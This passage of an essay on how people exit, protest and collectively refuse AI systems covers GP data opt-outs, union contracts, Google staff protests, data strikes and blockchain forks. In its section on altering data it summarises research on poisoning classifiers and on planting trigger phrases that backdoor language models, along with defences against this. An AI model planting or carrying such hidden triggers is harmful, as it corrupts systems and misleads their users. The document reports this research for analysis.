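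A very good exit option can also leave a system in place. If E rises to 0.9 while L is back at 1.5, the translator leaves without complaining, because leaving is worth 0.9 and complaining successfully is worth only 0.8. The platform would have given way if anyone had complained. Clark, Golder and Golder call it tragic when wealthy parents who could have forced a state school to reform go private instead, and the same thing happened with the Nigerian railway. The translators with the best alternatives leave, and those who remain have less to threaten the platform with.

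Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* presents a different game, in which exit causes losses and voice means a share in setting the organisation's policy. In this game too, members benefit from voice because it gives them part of what everyone gains when nobody leaves.

### Silence and prediction

In the game, a trapped person neither complains nor leaves, which to an outsider looks the same as contentment. Clark, Golder and Golder give the example of East Germany, which most observers thought was stable until Hungary opened its border with Austria in May 1989. Once East Germans could leave, they held mass protests in Leipzig and East Berlin. An operator that cites a low complaint rate as proof of satisfaction may be making the same mistake as those observers.

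An exit may be working even if nobody uses it, so it is also a mistake to judge one by how many people leave. Clark, Golder and Golder add an earlier move to the game, in which the government decides whether to take anything from someone. If the government depends on that person and they could credibly leave, it doesn't take from them, so they never have to complain or leave.

All this assumes that each side knows the other's position. When the operator can't tell who would leave, people who can't leave can benefit. Suppose the operator thinks there is a probability p that a person who complains would leave if ignored. Ignoring the complaint is then worth 1 + (1 − p)L on average, and giving way is worth L, so giving way is better when p × L is above 1. If L is 1.5, the operator gives way when it thinks more than two in three of those complaining would leave, and the rest, who could not have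 left, benefit too.

Clark, Golder and Golder conclude that people without a credible exit should be careful not to reveal that they lack one. More capable AI makes that advice harder to follow, because a platform that can predict from a translator's record whether they have other offers can make concessions to those who do and ignore the rest. Translators without offers are then no longer protected by the platform's uncertainty about who might leave. A rule against using such predictions in handling complaints would burden platforms little and might preserve some of that protection, though it would be difficult to enforce.

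### People who cannot leave

The A-level students of 2020 are hard for this theory to explain, because they had almost no way to exit, yet the government dropped the grading model after they protested. Clark, Golder and Golder can answer this because they count voting against a government as a kind of exit, and the students had families who vote. But such a broad definition makes the theory hard to test, since almost any successful protest can be attributed to a threat to withdraw support. The game also treats a group as a single player, so it cannot explain how many separate, angry people become a group that can make a threat.

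Critics of the model argue that having no way out can unite people. Suppose a dictator multiplies the price of water by five. Nobody can do without water or buy it more cheaply elsewhere, so each person's only hope is that everyone will resist. Protesting alone is dangerous and useless, but it becomes safer and more worthwhile as others join. A small protest can grow very quickly once people expect it to. Personal ties also help, and they are stronger where the difficulty of moving has kept people living or working together for years.

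Voice can also work here without any threat to leave. The dictator doesn't know how much people will bear. Early protests show this, and a sensible dictator backs down before they become a revolt. An elected government has more reason to listen, because it often shares some goals with the people complaining, such as a growing economy.

On this account, people have influence when leaving is very easy, lose it as leaving gets harder, and regain it as leaving becomes impossible. They are weakest in the middle, where leaving is too hard to be much of a threat but still possible for the most determined, who leave one by one instead of organising. Influence dips there because people can also stay and say nothing, whereas Hirschman expected more voice wherever there was less exit.

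Nobody has measured this curve, so it is only an argument. *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) offers some support for one end of it. In its model, customers are more likely to use voice in markets with few competitors. In its data on tweets to major US airlines, people complained more when service got worse, especially where the airline had a large share of the flights. But tweeting takes far less effort than organising a campaign against a benefits agency.

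Robodebt suggests that being unable to leave is not enough to make people reject a system together. Its recipients had even less chance of leaving than the A-level students, yet its income averaging lasted for years. The students all got their results on the same morning and already knew one another from school, whereas Robodebt's letters reached people separately over several years, each about a private debt. Most AI decision systems also decide cases one at a time as they come in, so the people affected may be trapped without ever meeting.

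Which theory to use depends on the setting. Hirschman assumed that decline was accidental and that managers would want to fix it if they knew. This fits reasonably well for a hospital whose triage software has got worse for some patients without the staff noticing, where the main need is for complaints to reach someone. Clark, Golder and Golder assume that the authority took something on purpose and that its gain is the other side's loss, which fits the translator's platform better. The critics' account suits a school district or a large workplace, where one change affects many connected people at once. None of these theories helps much when a landlord's software rejects a tenant who never learns that the software exists. That tenant has no service to leave, doesn't know what to complain about and can't find the other people it rejected.

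Because of the dip, a poor opt-out might be worse than none. If leaving requires a long form and means slower service, the most persistent objectors may leave while everyone else stays and says nothing. An opt-out should therefore be practical for ordinary people to use, or come with something that helps those who stay to act together.

### Users and decision subjects

Opting out is the most common form of exit that operators of AI systems offer, and it works much better for users than for decision subjects. A user can close an account and often pays a fee that the operator would lose. A benefits claimant whose payments depend on a model could usually avoid the model only by giving up the benefit, which puts E far below 0. A job applicant can withdraw more easily, but an employer with hundreds of other applicants loses almost nothing, which puts L close to 0. Either problem is enough to make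 a complaint useless in the game.

Even users can find it hard to leave. In *Beloved Afterlives*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 93 services connected with AI "resurrection", which means making a dead person or pet seem present again through a chatbot, a synthetic voice or an animated picture. These include some fairly static memorial pages and 23 general-purpose tools for copying a voice or personality. They read the pages visible without an account and recorded what each service promised to people who wanted to leave.

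Only 15 of the services offered a clear way for people to export their material, while 53 offered partial export and 25 showed none. Deletion was easier to find: 53 services would delete on request and 16 let people delete their account, but 15 were unclear about deletion and 9 showed no way to do it. If a service offers deletion without export, a mourner must either stay or lose the recordings. Even exporting the files may not be enough, because people often return for the conversation, which runs on the provider's software.

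These figures measure how difficult it is to leave a service, based on what companies publish. Shi and DiFranzo did not test whether deletion works or whether account holders get better tools after logging in. One person did most of the coding, nearly all the searches were in English, and the evidence for 20 services was weak. Excluding those 20 changes little, since information on deletion or export was still inadequate at 58 of the remaining 73.

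Some of the people these services affect never joined them. A brother may hate the chatbot his sister has made of their mother, but he has no account to close. Only 11 of the 93 services described a clear process for having an impersonation or disputed content taken down. Most of the others had a general report form or an email address, and 18 had no visible route. When AI-made videos of the dead Chinese celebrity Qiao Renliang circulated in 2024, his father said nobody had consulted the family, and he asked for the videos to be removed. Later reports said they had been taken down, but Shi and DiFranzo could not confirm that every platform had removed them. The father needed a right to object that did not depend on being a customer, which better export would not have given him.

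### England's GP data plan

People in England opted out on a much larger scale in 2021. On 12 May the government launched General Practice Data for Planning and Research, a plan to copy patients' records from their family doctors (GPs) into one central database, with direct identifiers disguised. The plan involved no decisions by AI, but developers train medical AI on such records. The people who opted out refused a use of their data without having to show that anything in it was wrong.

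Patients had two ways to opt out and could easily choose the wrong one. According to the campaign group medConfidential's *Collecting GP data* (2021), an opt-out lodged with the GP would keep a patient's records from going to NHS Digital, the body that ran the collection. Patients had to lodge it by 23 June, because NHS Digital would keep anything it had already collected. The other, the national data opt-out, only stopped NHS Digital from passing on identifiable data for research and planning, not from collecting records. Neither opt-out affected a patient's own care, so patients gave up less by opting out than people usually do when they leave a public service.

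The number of national opt-outs rose from 1,650,355 on 1 May 2021 (NHS Digital, 2021) to 3,032,917 on 1 July, or 4.97% of patients registered with a GP (NHS Digital, *National Data Opt-out, July 2021*, 2021). Of these, 1,275,153 had been added since 1 June. *NHS national data opt-outs* (Tazare, Henderson and colleagues, 2024) found that the rate more than doubled among people in their forties, to 6.04%, but barely changed among young children and the very old. At the end of June, the rate ranged from 2.31% in Doncaster to 11.35% in Oldham, with no clear link to how poor an area was.

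The government retreated in stages. On 8 June, as Computer Weekly recorded, NHS Digital postponed the collection by two months. On 19 July it dropped the new start date of 1 September as well. NHS Digital's *New plans to increase protection and strengthen security for GP data collection* (2021) set three conditions for starting:

- patients could opt out at any time and have data deleted even after collection;
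- approved researchers would work on the data inside a secure environment that it could not leave;
- a public campaign had made more people aware of the plan.

NHS Digital's *Secretary of State letter to general practice* also confirmed the withdrawal of the formal notice under which practices would have supplied the data. The collection did not restart. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, reported that NHS Digital had cut the programme's 2022/23 budget from £8.8 million to £2.5 million. Nobody clearly ended the plan. NHS England's *Retire GP Data for Planning and Research Standard* (2025) records the retirement of its technical standard on 30 October 2025, but NHS Digital's *General Practice Data for Planning and Research (GPDPR)*, a web page last edited in February 2026, still gave a contact address for the programme team.

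The evidence is too weak to say that 1.3 million people stopped the plan by opting out. The first postponement came on 8 June, two weeks before the opt-out deadline, and one of its stated purposes was to give people more time to opt out. The promise of a secure environment also had to satisfy doctors' organisations and the National Data Guardian, an official watchdog, so patients were not the only ones applying pressure.

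The loss of data alone was probably too small to stop the plan. Tazare and colleagues considered a hypothetical study of 10 million adults, looking for a rise in a rare cancer from 1 to 1.22 cases per 100,000 people a year. The study would have an 80% chance of detecting the rise with everyone's records, and a 78% chance if 5% of people opted out at random.

The opt-outs probably mattered more as voice than as exit. NHS Digital counted and published them, and their timing left little doubt about what people objected to, so ministers learned far more from them than they would have from the silent departures Hirschman described. Other institutions could easily copy this by requiring operators to publish opt-out figures whenever they change by more than a set amount, as NHS Digital did when the national rate changed by more than 0.1%.

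Stopping the collection also protected the 95% of patients who had not used the national opt-out, many of whom had not chosen to stay in. In late July, Computer Weekly reported an estimate that about half of adults in England, some 20 million people, were still unaware of the scope of the plan. An opt-out treats silence as agreement, which is hard to defend when so many people don't know what they are agreeing to.

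But the opt-out covers most research and planning, so a patient who objected to one database also withdrew from much unrelated work. Few seem to have opted back in after the plan stalled, as the opt-out rate was 5.39% in November 2021 and 5.40% in January 2024. An opt-out for a single system, with a reminder when that system closes, would have let people refuse the database without withdrawing from everything else.

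The retreat also did not settle whether the state may use GP records in this way. NHS England is widening research on them through OpenSAFELY, a secure platform that dates from the pandemic. The platform resembles the environment promised in 2021 and may well satisfy people who disliked the original design, but those who objected to the purpose gained only a delay. The government is now seeking a single record for every patient in England through a Health Bill, as PoliticsHome's *The single patient record must have trust built into it* (2026) describes. In *Data sovereignty and stewardship*, Ali (2026), a trainee GP, points out that each practice now decides how to share its patients' records and worries about a proposed shift of control from clinicians to politicians.

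The pressure from opt-outs continues on a smaller scale. *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported about 60,000 more opt-outs in four months. The minister, James Frith, linked the rise to mistrust of Palantir, the American company behind the NHS's Federated Data Platform. (Frith's letter put the opt-out rate before the 2021 surge below 1%, but the official figures put it at nearly 3%.) The rise is only about 0.1% of England's population, yet Frith warned that the government's ten-year health plan might not deliver its benefits if patients stopped sharing their data. In the terms of the game, he was admitting that L is high for patients as a whole, even though losing any one patient's data would hardly affect the NHS.

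### What an opt-out leaves in place

The calculation about the rare cancer is a problem for people who opt out in order to stop a system. If a study works almost as well without 5% of the population, its findings will still describe people like those who left. Officials or companies can then apply rules derived from everyone else's records to the people who removed their own.

If one family had managed to leave the Dutch childcare benefits system, the system's nationality rule would still have raised suspicion about every other family with the same background. The family might also have met a similar rule at another agency. In 1970, Hirschman made the related point that parents who take their child out of a bad state school still live in a society where that school educates everyone else.

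Opt-outs also have gaps that matter more as developers train AI on data about whole populations. Tazare and Strongman, two of the researchers behind the opt-out study, note that the national opt-out does not apply to anonymised data or high-level statistics. HSJ reported in *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns* that NHS England had paused an AI project over how its developers had used the GP records of 57 million people for training. medConfidential, a campaign group, argues in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) that researchers are working around patients' choices. Whatever researchers intend, deleting a record does not by itself undo a model's training on it, so opting out after training may not change the model.

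Leaving can even make things worse for the group a person belongs to. Tazare and colleagues give the example of children with learning disabilities early in the pandemic. Learning disability was strongly associated with dying of COVID-19, but so few children died that researchers struggled to study the link in children. If many families of disabled children opted out, even if each had a good reason, doctors would know less about the risk to all of their children. Researchers cannot correct for this, because the missing records are the ones that would show how people who left differ from those who stayed. The same could happen with a hiring or lending model trained on whoever remains.

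Opting out can still protect a person's privacy, and a published surge of opt-outs can alarm a minister. But the database would have remained useful after a far larger surge than the one in 2021. In the hypothetical cancer study, researchers would still have a 71% chance of detecting the rise if one patient in five opted out. Patients who wanted no database at all needed someone with the power to decide against building it.

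## How separate refusals become a collective one

People who have no authority to stop a system can still make it hard to run if enough of them refuse together. Whether refusing makes sense for one person depends on what everyone else will do, as in the example of the dictator who raised the price of water.

### When joining is worth the cost

Suppose a model sets the shifts of 100 warehouse workers, and the managers will drop it if at least 60 of them refuse the shifts it assigns. A worker who refuses loses pay worth 20, whatever happens. Taking part in a successful refusal is worth 100. If p is the chance that enough others join, B the benefit and c the cost, then joining is worthwhile when

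p × B > c

Here p must be above 20% for a worker to refuse. If the workers all expect nobody else to refuse, p is close to 0 and nobody refuses. If they all expect everyone else to refuse, p is close to 1 and they all refuse. In both cases their expectation proves correct, and the outcome is stable because no worker gains by switching alone. The workers may dislike the model just as much when nobody refuses as when everyone does.

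Between the two, a small change in expectations can change whether a worker refuses. Each worker needs at least 59 of the other 99 to join. A worker who thinks each colleague is 50% likely to refuse, independently of the rest, should expect about a 3.5% chance of success and accept the shifts. If the worker thinks each colleague is 60% likely to refuse, the chance of success rises to about 58%, and the worker should refuse.

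This assumes that only those who join benefit, but if the managers drop the model, they drop it for everyone, including those who kept working. A worker who cares only about the shifts should join only if their own refusal is likely to be the one that brings the total to 60. Even when each colleague is 60% likely to refuse, the chance of that is about 8%, too low to justify joining. So people who join must also get something that others don't, such as the respect of their colleagues, or the group must penalize those who stay out. Trade unions try to do both.

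### Why a known date helps

James Fearon's *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2006) models the same problem between citizens and a ruler. The ruler repeatedly divides the country's income and can keep all of it. Citizens can protest, at some loss to themselves, but they remove the ruler only if enough of them do so. When everyone can see what everyone else receives, citizens can deter cheating by agreeing to all protest whenever the ruler cheats anyone. Each takes part because staying home would break the agreement, and the ruler would then give them nothing.

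Fearon doubts that this would work in a large population, where nobody would notice one absence. The problem gets worse when people can see only how the ruler treats them personally. If small protests are also invisible to everyone else, the only peaceful outcome is that the ruler keeps everything. Robodebt's recipients were in much the same position.

Regular elections can help citizens act together against a ruler. Everyone knows the date, so if the ruler cancels the vote or ignores the result, everyone sees it at once and knows that the others have seen it too. The result also combines the experiences of citizens who each knew only how they had been treated themselves. Citizens must still be able to remove the ruler by protesting, but they no longer have to guess when others will act.

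An AI system could have a fixed date by which the people subject to it must vote on whether to keep it. An operator that skipped the vote would give all of them the same grievance on the same day. They could also ask a court to enforce the vote, whereas Fearon's citizens have no court above the ruler to enforce the rules. But if no court would act and the people had nothing to withhold from the operator, the operator could safely skip the vote.

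### Withdrawing labour

A union contract already has such a date, the day it expires. The contract between the studios and the Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents US film and television writers, expired on 1 May 2023. WGA members went on strike the next day and stayed out for 148 days. WGA's *What We Won* compares what the guild demanded with what it got, and WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, updated in November 2026, gives the terms now in force.

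| Issue | Guild's demand in 2023 | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts by AI | AI may not write or rewrite scripts | AI does not count as a writer; studios must disclose AI material and cannot require writers to use AI | Same |
| AI text as a starting point | AI text may not serve as source material | AI text does not count as source material when the guild's rules set credit and pay | Same |
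| Training AI on scripts | Not allowed | No ban; the guild may still argue that it is illegal | Studios must tell the guild if they license scripts for training, and the guild can ask to discuss it |

Before the strike, the studios had rejected all the AI demands and offered annual meetings about technology. The writers won much more than that, but not the ban they had asked for. A studio may still generate a script with AI, but it can't pay a writer only the lower rewrite fee to revise it, so it has less reason to generate one. The agreement is a repair rather than a wholesale rejection, although it binds the studios and gives each writer a right to refuse the tools.

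The strike was also about much more than AI. The guild valued its demands at $429 million a year, the studios' offer at $86 million and the final deal at $233 million, mostly for items such as pay and staffing. Nobody knows how many writers would have struck for five months over AI alone.

The 2026 round took three weeks and ended without a strike, according to TheWrap's *WGA, AMPTP Make Tentative Agreement Official*. Members approved the deal by 4,282 votes to 456 (WGA, 2026). The WGA said its main aim was to rescue its health fund, which gets $280 million in new money from the studios. The gain on AI training was modest. A guild memo quoted in TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP* described the new clause as a chance to negotiate payment, but according to the guild's summary of the contract, the clause guarantees only a discussion on request. Under either description,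 writers can't block a licence, and the contract runs until May 2030.

Screen actors got a stronger rule on "synthetic performers", AI-generated characters that do not copy a particular actor. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*, a producer who wants to use one must negotiate with the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, and show that it adds "significant additional value" compared with a human actor or a digital copy of one. The contract does not define that phrase. If the two sides disagree, the union can ask an arbitrator for damages, which may exceed what an actor would have earned. Such damages might deter most producers, but a studio willing to pay them could perhaps go ahead anyway. Only 19.25% of union members returned ballots in the vote to ratify the contract.

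### Google's staff, in 2018 and 2026

Workers can also refuse to build a system that someone else will use. In 2018 Google was helping the US Defense Department analyse drone footage with AI under Project Maven. Almost 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Google to Separate from Project Maven*. On 1 June executives told staff that Google would not renew the contract. However, The Intercept (2018) reported that Google would keep working on Maven until March 2019 and had not promised to refuse other military AI contracts.

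Google's staff had ended the company's part in Maven, but according to TechForge (2019), the data analysis company Palantir took up the work. Google soon published a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, but dropped it in February 2025.

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, later rising to about 1,000, but Google told staff it was proud to work with the military. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, asked current and former employees why they had lost influence. One who had resigned over Maven said Google later closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. A researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, said many colleagues had not heard of the deal or the letter.

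In terms of the warehouse example, employees who can't see one another's objections will underestimate p. Layoffs raise c, because a person who loses this job may struggle to find another. Managers who expect AI to replace engineers also have less reason to fear losing them. Google could also point out that several competitors had accepted similar terms. Two disputes are too few to show which of these factors mattered most.

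An employee can only refuse alone if too few colleagues will join in. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who worked on electricity grids, used sick leave and holiday to stop work the day after Google announced its Pentagon deal. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she resigned in October. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) credits her with helping to force Google to reverse course on gagging former staff. That change may help remaining employees, because former staff can tell them how widely others share their doubts.

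About 1,200 DeepMind staff in London will soon vote on whether a union should negotiate for them. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the organisers want a contract that lets employees refuse certain projects on ethical grounds. This would make refusing easier for each employee, but Google could still give the work to someone else unless a large share of the people able to do it also refused.

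### Withdrawing data

Most decision subjects don't work for the operator, but many supply data that it needs. In a data strike, people withhold or delete their data together to make a model worse. In *"Data Strikes"*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated strikes against film recommendation systems and found that the strikes could put real pressure on a company.

Large datasets are harder to damage, as the calculation about England's GP records showed. A strike probably works better when the people who join it are unusual, but the model may then get worse mainly for people like them.

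A data dispute can also draw in people with other kinds of influence. In January 2019 IBM published about a million photographs of people, taken from the photo site Flickr, to improve facial recognition, and promised that people could opt out. Some sued together instead, while researchers, campaigners and technology workers opposed facial recognition more widely. In June 2020 IBM announced that it would no longer offer, develop or research the technology. *From Individual Consent to Collective Refusal* (Zong, 2020) uses the case to argue that separate choices about consent cannot change a system that uses everyone's data. So many groups applied pressure that IBM's decision cannot be attributed to the lawsuits alone, and it did not bind other companies.

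### Altering data

People can also keep supplying data but change it. *AI resistance* (2025), an article from the Berlin research institute HIIG, describes artists who make tiny changes to their images so that models trained on them malfunction. It compares this to sabotaging factory machines.

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, worked out how many people such a campaign needs. In their model, a company trains a classifier, which is a program that assigns labels, on data from a large population. Members of a collective add an agreed signal to their own data and attach the label they want the classifier to learn. Freelancers might put an unusual character at regular intervals in their CVs and list a particular skill. The campaign succeeds if the classifier later gives that label to people who add the signal. The lowest success rate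 they can count on is

S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × Δ × ξ − ε / (1 − ε)

- S is the share of people who get the chosen label when they add the signal.
- α (alpha) is the collective's share of the training data.
- ξ (xi) is how often the signal already appears in ordinary data.
- Δ (delta) is how strongly the ordinary data favour some other label where the signal appears. It is at most 1.
- ε (epsilon) is how far the company's classifier falls short of the best one for its data.

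Suppose the collective supplies 1% of the data, the signal appears in 0.1% of ordinary records, Δ is 1 and ε is 0. Then (1 − α) / α is 99, and S is at least 1 − 99 × 0.001, or about 90%. Such a small group can succeed because the classifier has few other examples of the signal to learn from. If the signal already appeared in 5% of ordinary records, the lower bound would be negative and guarantee nothing.

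Hardt and colleagues tested the theory by training a language model more than 2,000 times on tens of thousands of freelancers' CVs. The results followed the predictions closely, and very small collectives had a large effect.

A collective may also want a classifier to ignore something, as families in the Dutch childcare benefits system might have wanted it to ignore nationality. This is usually harder than getting it to respond to a signal, because the collective can't choose a rare one and has to outweigh whatever pattern everyone else's records contain.

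Research since 2025 has made the method look both more powerful and less dependable. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted 250 documents in the training data of language models of several sizes. Each model then produced gibberish after a trigger phrase, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. This fits the formula, because a phrase that nobody else uses makes ξ almost zero.

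*Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) found that a second group acting at the same time could cut the first group's success by as much as 75%, even unintentionally. Companies can also defend themselves. *LightShed* (Foerster and colleagues, 2025) detected 99.98% of the images that artists had altered with Nightshade, a popular tool, and could largely remove the alterations. A campaign that depends on a published tool may therefore not work for long.

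Even a successful campaign usually changes what a system does without ending it. The freelancers in the model benefit only if the platform keeps using the classifier, because their gain is the label it gives them. A group that made the classifier useless could do more to end the system, but the operator might buy other data or go back to an older version. Changing data can also be risky for the people who do it. Although artists may freely alter their own pictures, a benefits claimant who altered an official form could be prosecuted for fraud.

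### Leaving together

People who leave one at a time usually leave behind whatever they helped to build, but members of some online communities can take a copy with them. A blockchain, for example, is a shared record, often of who owns what, that many computers keep synchronized. Users who reject a decision can "fork" the blockchain by copying the record and continuing separately under different rules.

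In March 2020, users of Steem, a blockchain for social media, launched a copy of the network called Hive to reject the control of the entrepreneur Justin Sun. Sun had bought the company behind Steem and, with help from several cryptocurrency exchanges, had won control of the elected positions that ran the network. Hive kept most users' posts and balances but left out the large holding that Sun had acquired. Steem carried on under its new management, so only those who moved to Hive escaped Sun's control.

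Other online organisations hold money in common and let members vote on how to spend it. Moloch DAO, set up in 2019 to fund software for the Ethereum blockchain, gave members a right to "rage quit". After a spending proposal passed, members who had not voted for it had about a week to leave with their share of the funds. If so many left that less than a third of the shares remained, the proposal failed. Members who left only to protect their own money could therefore collectively veto a decision.

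Nouns DAO, another such organisation, dealt with the coordination problem more directly. Members who wanted to leave put their tokens, which represented their shares, into a holding account. The split went ahead only if they had committed at least 20% of all tokens. Under a rule like this, people bear the burden of refusing only if enough others join. The condition for signing up is therefore p × B > p × c instead of p × B > c, so anyone for whom B is greater than c can safely sign up. Members holding over half the tokens left in September 2023, taking about $27 million. Many of those tokens belonged to traders who had noticed that a share of the funds was worth more than the token's market price, so the number who left greatly overstates how many objected to how the organisation was run.

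The same rule could help people with no tokens. Delivery drivers could sign a pledge to refuse a pay model once, say, 60% of them have signed. If the organisers kept the names secret until then, the operator could not single out the first to sign.

In *Effective Voice*, Frey and Schneider (2020) warn against expecting too much from exit. Online, people can leave a group by pressing a button and copy open software with a single command, yet a few companies still control most of the places where people meet. The hard part is convincing others to move. A platform may profit when someone leaves one of its communities in disgust, because the departure gives it information useful for advertising.

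Frey and Schneider argue that users lack "effective voice", meaning speech that has a binding effect under a transparent process, such as a vote. They contrast it with "affective voice", which tries to move or persuade others. By these definitions, the letter against Google's 2026 military deal was affective voice, and the writers' vote on their contract was effective voice. Affective voice can still succeed, as when Reddit's volunteer moderators acted together and forced out its chief executive. But whoever runs the platform decides whether to give way, and users must persuade them again the next time.

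Forks and rage quits are also limited as models for public institutions, because they work for people who own a share of something they can divide or copy. A benefits claimant, for example, can't leave with a share of the welfare budget.

### What lists of resistance record

Several groups have begun to collect cases of people refusing AI. The AI Resist List, launched in May 2026, includes lawsuits, union campaigns, art projects and technical tools. Molnar, whose university laboratory supports the project, describes in *The World Is Already Resisting AI* (2026) how its compilers chose the entries. They contacted every initiative they named and, with one exception, included only those that consented. They also deliberately looked outside Europe and North America, and nearly six in ten of the entries tied to a region come from what the project calls the Global Majority.

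Those choices protect people and correct an old imbalance, but they make the list a poor guide to how often refusal works. People who refuse secretly or fear their employer are less likely to agree to appear, and campaigns that collapsed early may have left nobody to ask. The list also counts very different things as resistance, including a project that may change minds but didn't require any operator to stop anything. In Quilicura, Chile, residents spent 12 hours answering 25,000 questions that people had typed into what looked like a chatbot, to make the users think about what they were handing over to AI.

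In some entries, people come much closer to challenging an AI decision system. A Japanese union asked a Tokyo labour commission to make IBM disclose the data behind an AI system that helped set wages. According to Molnar, the case ended in a settlement with terms that favoured the union. IBM's employees were subject to the system's decisions but could also withhold their work, which gave them an advantage over people whom a model assesses for a loan or a benefit. Even so, the union had asked for information about the system rather than its removal.

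An earlier survey by Şimşek and Yasar, which HIIG summarises, covers the creative industries, migration, medicine, higher education, defence and the environment, but not welfare. They do not claim the survey is complete, but the omission is consistent with James and colleagues' observation that collective refusal in social welfare is hard to find.

### Who pays and who is missing

Refusal usually also harms people other than those who refuse. The 2023 writers' strike halted much of US film and television production, including the work of crew members who had no vote on the strike. Some people also have too much to lose by refusing. A well-paid engineer can resign more easily than a colleague whose visa depends on the job. Zong acknowledges that many forms of collective refusal rely on privileged access to institutions such as the courts, which respond only after someone has suffered harm.

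Many of the people a system affects most have nothing to withhold. The people in Project Maven's drone footage could not strike against Google, so they depended on its engineers to object for them. The engineers had their own reasons to object, and the people in the footage had no say over when the engineers should stop objecting.

In Fearon's model, a ruler can stay in power by looking after a group just large enough to remove the ruler, while everyone else gets nothing. An operator could do the same. Google, for example, could give its engineers a generous right to decline military projects, lose very few engineers, and keep selling its models to the military.

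## Who can order a system stopped, and whether the order holds

People who refuse a system together can make it expensive to run, but somebody with authority over it still has to order it stopped. That can be the operator, a court, a regulator, a legislature or city council, or in some countries the elected representatives of the workforce. Even then, the order may take years to have much effect. Idaho's health department agreed in a 2017 settlement to replace a formula that set disabled people's care budgets, and in early 2026 it was still looking for a replacement.

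### What collections of cases can show

Three research teams have collected cases in which people tried to end a system.

Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, found 61 automated systems that governments in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States had cancelled or paused. They asked experts and searched news reports and official documents, mostly during 2020. They then studied 12 of the systems closely and interviewed 23 people. Governments had already put 31 of the systems into use, had piloted 9 and were still developing or investigating 3. The other 18 were bans or moratoria that came before any known use, though some police forces may have tried the technology without saying so.

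The most common factor, in 31 cases, was the government's own doubt that the system worked, which is little help to people who object to a system that works well. Criticism or protest by civil society played a part in 26 cases, critical reporting in 24 and legal action in 19. Cases had more than two factors on average.

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) uses public records to build timelines of 40 campaigns, including ones that failed. In 24 of them, the operator had abandoned the system by the time of writing. The paper describes six phases, which can repeat or come out of order. People discover a system or the harm it does, diagnose how it works, and disseminate their criticism. A dialogue with the operator follows, then a decision. The last phase is the system's "death", when the operator winds it down and people seek redress for what it did to them.

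Pi and colleagues started from 87 candidates, drawn partly from Johnson and colleagues' collection, and kept 43 in which identifiable people made a concrete demand of an identifiable organisation. They sorted the organisations' responses into six kinds:

- denying responsibility, as when Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity;
- denying the harm or playing it down;
- restricting who may challenge the system, and where;
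- defending the algorithm, or blaming the staff who used it;
- withholding information, for example as a trade secret;
- conceding a little, or conceding late.

Five factors shaped what happened next: whether people could trace a tangible harm to somebody, whether they had allies and publicity, what the organisation would lose by giving way, whether anyone could enforce a decision, and how people framed their demand. Strength in one did not make up for weakness in another. Clear evidence of harm mattered most early on, and enforcement once people had won.

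These collections don't give reliable success rates. Systems ended in all 61 of Redden and colleagues' cases, in 24 of Johnson and colleagues' 40, and in 16 of the 43 that Pi and colleagues list. The rates range from 100% to 37% because the teams chose their cases differently. Redden and colleagues searched only for systems that governments had stopped. The other two teams wanted varied, well-documented cases, and stopped adding more when they no longer learned anything new from them. A campaign that failed before any journalist noticed it would not appear in either collection. The collections also overlap, so adding them together would count some systems twice.

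The teams also use "abandoned" loosely. Johnson and colleagues count PredPol, a program that forecasts where crimes will happen, as abandoned because at least one city dropped it, although dozens of others had contracts for it. Pi and colleagues list the Idaho formula as both abandoned and ongoing, and a court found it still in use in 2025.

The counts of factors need similar care. Critical reporting played a part in 39% of the cancellations that Redden and colleagues studied. That figure alone doesn't show that the reporting made a difference, because journalists might have criticised the same share of the systems that governments kept. The collections are much more useful for learning how systems end than for predicting whether one will.

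### Who can give the order

| Who stops the system | Who can start the process | Grounds | Time it can take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The operator, at any time | Any | Days or weeks |
| Court | Someone with the right to sue | The system, or the law behind it, breaks a higher law | About two years for SyRI, four for the first Idaho ruling |
| Regulator | The regulator, often after a complaint | A breach of the rules it enforces | Often years |
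| Legislature or city council | Its members, often after a campaign | Anything that can win a vote | Months, if the votes are there |
| German works council | The works council | The system can monitor employees | Before the system starts |

Operators chose to end most of the abandoned systems in Johnson and colleagues' collection, and they can act very fast. In December 2020 Stanford Health Care apologised and dropped an algorithm for allocating COVID-19 vaccines within days, after trainee doctors protested that it had left out frontline staff. Oregon's child welfare agency had spent four years piloting a tool for predicting mistreatment when the Associated Press published a story about it, and the agency decided to stop two weeks later.

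But nobody outside can make an operator choose this, and the operator can reverse its decision. Johnson and colleagues also found that consumer products were stopped sooner than systems that organisations used on people who might not know about them, so this route works worst for decision subjects. A company may even have agreed by contract not to stop. According to Pi and colleagues, the contract for Project Nimbus, under which Google serves the Israeli government, prevents the company from withdrawing its services, so employees who protested against the project were asking Google to break its contract.

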